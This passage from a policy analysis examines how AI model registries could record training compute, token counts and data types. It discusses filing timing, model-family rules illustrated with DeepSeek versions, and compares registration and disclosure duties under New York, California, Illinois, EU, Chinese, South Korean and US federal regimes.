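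That compromise works badly now that the leading laboratories use stronger models internally than the ones they sell. OpenAI's record of its pretraining progress included a model it had not released. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. The figure doesn't separate released models from unreleased ones, but it shows how quickly a company's own staff can become heavy users.

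Under the release rule, a company could use a model to write much of its code for a year without registering it. A company would also never have to register a model it judged too dangerous to sell. If a company released a small model distilled from an unreleased one, the small model's entry could not include a registration number for its teacher. The rule also leaves room for dispute because the duty applies when a developer gives "members of the public" access. A developer that gave a model to forty selected companies could argue that none of them was a member of the public.

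### Registration at the start of training

Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pretraining. The compute and token figures are only forecasts at that stage. For Soofi S, the planned token count for the main phase was about 15 percent too high. Officials can still learn that a very large run is about to begin without a figure accurate to within 5 percent.

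| When the developer files | State of the figures | Are internal models covered? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| On committing chips to pretraining | Forecasts; post-training barely planned | Yes | Some runs will fail, and a leak would reveal a company's plans |
| Before first internal use | Pretraining measured; post-training may continue | Yes | The law has to define internal use |
| Before public release | Measured | No | Officials may learn of a model long after it is in use |

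McKernon and colleagues worry about paperwork for experiments that are later abandoned. This concern is reasonable for small models but weak for large ones, because a company plans few runs above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and each costs so much that one more form hardly matters. The US Bureau of Industry and Security drafted a similar requirement in September 2024, which would have made companies report every quarter on qualifying work, including work planned for the next six months.

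An early filing gives more warning when the training run is longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer runs, and these have increased the warning time. But for runs that only just reach the compute threshold, faster data centers have shortened the warning to days.

The best arrangement is for a company to file twice. When it commits chips to a run, it would send a short notice listing the planned compute and tokens, each accurate to within a factor of two, and any hazardous categories of data. It would file the full entry before the model was released or used for work other than building and testing it, whichever came first. For internal models, officials would have to rely on data center records and on engineers who report violations.

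### Model families and the 20 percent rule

One name can cover many models. GPT-3 was originally eight models of very different sizes, and McKernon and colleagues count at least fifty that could now be called GPT-3. They would let developers group versions into a family with one main entry, much as the FDA lets a company register different doses of the same drug together. The entry would give full details of the version that ranks highest on each of four measures: size, total training compute, amount of data and specific dangerous abilities.

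A new version would need a complete entry if it exceeded the best earlier version by 20 percent on any of the first three. For dangerous abilities, the trigger would be a similar rise in a test score, or a fixed score such as 80 percent on a test of autonomous replication. For any other version, the developer would report only the name. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration would have to start a new family. (Elsewhere the proposal gives three years as an example of when a version needs a full entry.)

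The time limit exists because a model from 2030 could be far more capable than one from 2027 with the same size, compute and data. Two years is a generous limit by that reasoning, because if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a version released just inside the limit could match a model that would have needed nine times as much compute when the family began.

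To stop developers from putting all their models in one family, McKernon and colleagues would apply the same openness and security requirements to every version in a family. If one version crossed a threshold for new legal duties, those duties would apply to the whole family. This is a sensible deterrent for closed models, but developers of open-weight models can't improve the security of weights that people have already downloaded.

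The 20 percent rule has a gap if officials compare each version with the best one before it. A developer could then raise compute by 19 percent four times, doubling it, without filing a second full entry. Officials should instead compare each version with the last one that had a full entry.

### A model updated several times

DeepSeek's V3 and its successors show what difference this would make if the threshold were lower. All of them are below 10^26 FLOP, so the proposal would not have required DeepSeek to register any of them. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model by post-training V3, and Epoch AI counts the two as one model. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and capability scores.

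| Version | Released | Compute, in 10^24 FLOP | Rise over the best earlier version | Rise over the last full entry | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | First entry | First entry | 133.0 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 | 6 percent | 6 percent | 139.7 |
| V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.3 | None | None | 137.1 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 | 14 percent | 21 percent: full entry | 142.0 |
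| V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 5 percent | 5 percent | 146.6 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 | More than double: full entry | More than double: full entry | 149.7 |

If officials compared each version with the best earlier one, DeepSeek would file only names between V3 and V4-Pro, even though the score rose by almost 14 points, more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Comparing with the last full entry would catch the May update of R1, but by only one percentage point, well within the 10 percent tolerance for compute. Neither method would catch the original R1, which turned a chatbot into a reasoning model. A 20 percent rise in the general score wouldn't be a useful trigger either, because a score 20 percent above V3's is about 160, higher than V4-Pro's.

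The rule fails here because pretraining accounts for most of the total, so changes in post-training have little effect on it. A registry that recorded post-training compute separately could require a full entry whenever that figure doubled. Going by the differences in the table, R1 used about 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP more than V3, and its May update about 0.7 × 10^24 more, so both would need full entries. V3.2, at about 0.9 × 10^24, would not. These are small differences between rounded estimates, but DeepSeek would have the exact numbers.

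DeepSeek released V4-Pro 16 months after V3, so under the two-year limit it could have joined the same family, even though it came from a new pretraining run on more than twice as many tokens. A family should include only versions built on the same pretrained model. Erben and colleagues observe that frequent updates make it hard to tell new models from modified ones, and another study in the same European collection proposes deciding by how much a model's behaviour has changed. Shared pretraining is a cruder test, but it is much easier for a developer to apply on the day of a release.

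### The twice-yearly review

A developer would have to check its entries twice a year and confirm or correct them, even if it had released nothing new. A company might weaken the security around an old model, or open it to new users, years after the first filing. McKernon and colleagues thought the quarterly schedule in the American draft rule would be a constant burden and add little safety information, while a yearly one would leave entries out of date.

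Updating entries twice a year is reasonable for contact details and descriptions but too slow for changes that matter to safety. If a developer published a model's weights the day after a review, the registry could list the model as closed for another six months. Developers should report a change in openness, a serious loss of security or the addition of hazardous data within days. They should also name each new version when they release it and report its added compute and tokens.

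## What existing laws and government registers ask developers to record

New York opened a register for large AI developers on November 10, 2026. Its entries will list companies' names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the law doesn't require companies to disclose how they trained their models. Other American frontier AI laws also use training compute to decide which developers they cover, and then require safety documents. The European Union requires developers to record compute, data size and data types, but developers keep most of that record in their own files until an official asks for it.

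### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer must register by January 1 if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the register.

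Each company files a "disclosure statement". The statute, published as New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires it to identify:

- the developer and every name it does business under
- its main address and any offices in New York
- its major owners, meaning anyone with at least 5 percent of a private company (now or in the past five years) or 50 percent of a public one
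- three contacts

A company has to estimate its training compute to know whether the law covers it. National Law Review advises developers to record their "computing assumptions" in a memorandum, but the memorandum is for the company's own files. The register shows officials only that a company has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It doesn't identify the model or show how far its compute exceeded the threshold.

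The register also won't show when a company releases a new model. Developers renew their statements every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. Releasing a new model doesn't change any of the listed information.

In New York, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement, so the duty applies even if the company never sells the model. The law goes further in this respect than the 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues, which requires registration only before public release. Large developers must also send DIGIT a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports.

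The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest company that has to register. The Act's larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to failures such as not publishing a safety framework or not reporting an incident.

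DIGIT might be able to turn this into a model registry without a new law, which is probably the shortest route to a compute register in the United States. The statute requires a disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could add a line for each model's training compute. The statute lists addresses and owners but doesn't describe the list as complete, though a company might object that the list shows the legislature had only corporate identity in mind.

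### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The law doesn't create a register. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that New York and California require identical frameworks and reports. Developers must report safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post on their own websites a range for the number of data points they used.

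Illinois combined the two approaches in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Large developers will have to file almost the same disclosure statement as in New York, starting on the same day, but renew it every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a transparency report to give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments.

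Of these items, the kinds of output a model produces come closest to describing its training data. An official could learn from them that a model can produce speech, but not whether its developer trained it on isolated recordings of human voices.

Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require annual outside audits, which begin in 2028. Auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. They check whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports, but those rules don't require a compute figure. An auditor could still reasonably ask how the company decided which of its models were above 10^26 FLOP.

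A distilled model's compute total under state law may depend on details that the statutes leave open. Illinois counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and New York uses nearly the same wording. Neither statute mentions the compute used to generate synthetic data. If the earlier distillation example were fifty times larger, the student model would be above 10^26 FLOP by the European method of counting, but at only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if a state left out the compute used to run its teacher. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a separate test for distilled models, based on the cost of their compute, but the final definition has no such test.

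The threshold already misses important models. Kaplan puts most of the 2026 Claude models below it, so these laws probably wouldn't require transparency reports for them. Anthropic would still have to register if it had trained one model above the threshold, but its entry wouldn't show that the smaller models existed.

### The European Union

The EU has the closest thing to a central record of training compute. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10^25 FLOP or the company learns that it will. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the threshold, so the Commission should receive at least a compute estimate. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. This resembles the design McKernon and colleagues chose, in which names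 are public and details are confidential.

This record should cover far more models than the American laws do, because its threshold is ten times lower. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for instance, used almost enough compute in pretraining alone to reach the European threshold, but only about a tenth of the American one. Companies may have to notify the Commission while a model is still in training, since the two-week notification period can start when they learn that the model will cross the threshold.

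A company can argue in its notification that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the compute used. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the kinds of input and output, and the quality or size of the dataset, measured for example in tokens. Officials can therefore use a token count when deciding whether to designate a model, even though the duty to notify depends only on compute.

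Most providers of general-purpose models must record token counts and data types in their technical documentation. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice can record token counts, data types and compute in the code's Model Documentation Form. They keep the form for ten years after releasing the model and give information from it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Under the code, the AI Office should ask only for the parts it needs and explain why.

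The European system works well for investigating one model but badly for tracking many. With a registry, an official could find out how many models were trained on more than 30 trillion tokens in one search. Under the European system, the official has to identify every relevant model, write to each company with a justification and wait for the replies. But the AI Office holds much less information that could be stolen, and its staff don't have to process forms they may never use.

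Companies have already filled in the form, so the EU could create a registry by requiring them to submit it. This would add little paperwork. The main drawback would be a greater risk of exposing trade secrets, and the Commission would also need staff who could check the entries.

The Act's public summaries of training content, described earlier, don't give compute. The Act also sets up an EU public database of high-risk AI systems. This is a true government register, but it lists systems by use, such as screening job applicants, and doesn't require training compute or token counts.

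### China and South Korea

China registers services based on their potential to influence the public. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching a service. The filing covers the provider, the type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment. Rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services with the same potential influence to file too, and to undergo a security assessment. The administration publishes the names of registered generative AI services and counted 302 by the end of 2024.

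Neither training compute nor dataset size determines who must file. A small public chatbot may have to file, while a company that uses a very large model only internally does not. In practice, the filing process for generative AI is closer to licensing than to the 2024 proposal, because officials review a service before launch and can hold it back.

The Chinese system focuses much more on what the data contains than on how much there is. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers must inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Sampling is a practical way to check a large dataset, but the inspectors look for illegal or politically prohibited material, so passing does not show whether the data would give a model dangerous skills.

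According to practitioners, the application form also has questions about the size and sources of the training data and about computing resources. If officials keep the answers searchable, China may already have more of the facts McKernon and colleagues wanted than any Western government has. But a description of computing resources isn't a count of operations, and the published rules set no tolerance for either figure.

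South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the American state laws. Developers of systems that meet a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, set by decree, must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act doesn't create a register of models or require developers to report token counts or data types. Large foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative, which gives the government a contact, as New York's register does.

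### The US federal record

The federal government nearly collected compute information before the states did. Besides the model reports described earlier, President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report the location and total capacity of very large computing clusters. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have required developers to file quarterly reports and answer written questions about their training runs, but it never took effect. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

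His own order, 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), instead directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order includes no request for compute, token counts or data types. It states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That list doesn't include registration, but the order gives no agency the power to require it.

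Officials may still learn about training during these reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that participating companies could face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data, and that the details collected could attract attackers. The government would then take on some of the security risk of a registry without getting comparable entries for every developer.

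The companies' own commitments don't fill the gap. In September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

One bill in Congress would go much further. U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in March as H.R. 8094, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) require:

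- a summary of the sources of training data and how the developer collected it
- a broad description of the data's size and composition
- information on the computing power used to train and operate the model

The FTC would publish some of this on a central web page in a machine-readable format and withhold sensitive information. The bill would cover models above 10^26 FLOP, and smaller ones with more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or with high performance at tasks that pose significant risks. A developer that built on another covered model would have to link to that model's disclosures, which would help officials trace where the new model's abilities came from.

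H.R. 8094 is less exact than the 2024 proposal. A "broad description" of size could be a band as wide as Europe's, and the FTC would have to choose the units and any tolerance. The bill exempts fully open-source models. It lets developers redact information for security reasons but, unlike the Illinois law, doesn't name trade secrets as grounds for redaction. This omission would probably provoke strong opposition from the companies with the most to disclose.

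Other bills follow the states more closely. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June, also defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations and provides for licensed outside auditors. Their FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed in July with the same threshold. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That could have prevented New York from adding a compute field to its register. In November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would leave state laws in force where they are more protective.

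Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory risk frameworks, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may move faster than Congress.

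### Why lawmakers ask for safety documents

Compute is a convenient entry test because a developer can apply it before anyone evaluates the model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes it as measurable, knowable before training and tied to expensive hardware. The states also combine it with revenue, which spares small companies the heavier duties. After the 2023 order used 10^26, later lawmakers could copy the number instead of negotiating a new one.

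The states had good reasons to ask covered companies for safety documents rather than training details such as token counts. The state laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, which Illinois defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A safety framework can explain how a company protects its weights and when it would delay a release, which a token count can't show. A published framework also gives the state something to enforce, since Illinois can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own. Safety documents expose fewer trade secrets too, and a small office can read them without auditing training logs. This approach had broad support in Illinois, where the bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

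Critics of the compute test argue that it misses models it should cover, because better methods and post-training weaken the link between compute and capability. De Mooy therefore proposes pairing a public threshold with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for major changes after training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, warning that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold but imposed lighter duties.

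Critics also object to safety documents because each company writes its own standards and then reports on how well it met them. AP quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as saying that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. The institute wants audits for every frontier developer. Narrative documents are also hard to compare, as the scoring of Europe's early training summaries showed.

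These arguments justify asking for safety documents, but not leaving out the compute figure. The American state laws depend on a compute figure that companies don't have to submit. If a company with enough revenue doesn't register, New York can't tell from its own records whether the company is below the compute threshold or breaking the law. Companies near or above the threshold have already estimated their compute, so reporting it confidentially would take almost no work. The case for adding token counts and data types is weaker on these grounds, because no state uses either to decide who must register.

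### The regimes compared

The table is current as of December 2026. "Entry test only" means that compute determines whether the law applies, but the law doesn't specifically require developers to report how much they used.

| Regime | Government register? | Main coverage | Training compute | Token count or data size | Types of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, of companies | Above 10^26 FLOP; registration also requires revenue over $500 million | Entry test only | No | No |
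| California, SB 53 | No | Above 10^26 FLOP | Entry test only | No | No |
| California, AB 2013 | No; developers publish the information | Generative AI available to Californians | No | Number of data points, as a range | Yes, described in general terms |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yes, of companies | Same as New York | Entry test only | No | No |
| EU, notification duty | Yes, of models | Above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Not required | Not required |
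| EU, Model Documentation Form | No; developers keep it | General-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source ones | On request | On request | On request |
| EU, public training summary | No; developers publish it | General-purpose models | No | Broad bands | Yes |
| China, algorithm and generative AI filings | Yes, of algorithms and services | Public services that could influence opinion | Computing resources, by practitioners' accounts | Yes for generative AI, by practitioners' accounts | Sources and content checks |
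| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No | Above 10^26 FLOP for safety duties | Entry test only | No | No |
| US, Executive Order 14409 | No; voluntary reviews | Models chosen by a classified cyber test | No | No | No |
| US, H.R. 8094 (not enacted) | Yes, partly public | Above 10^26 FLOP, or widely used, or high-risk | Yes | Broad description | Yes |
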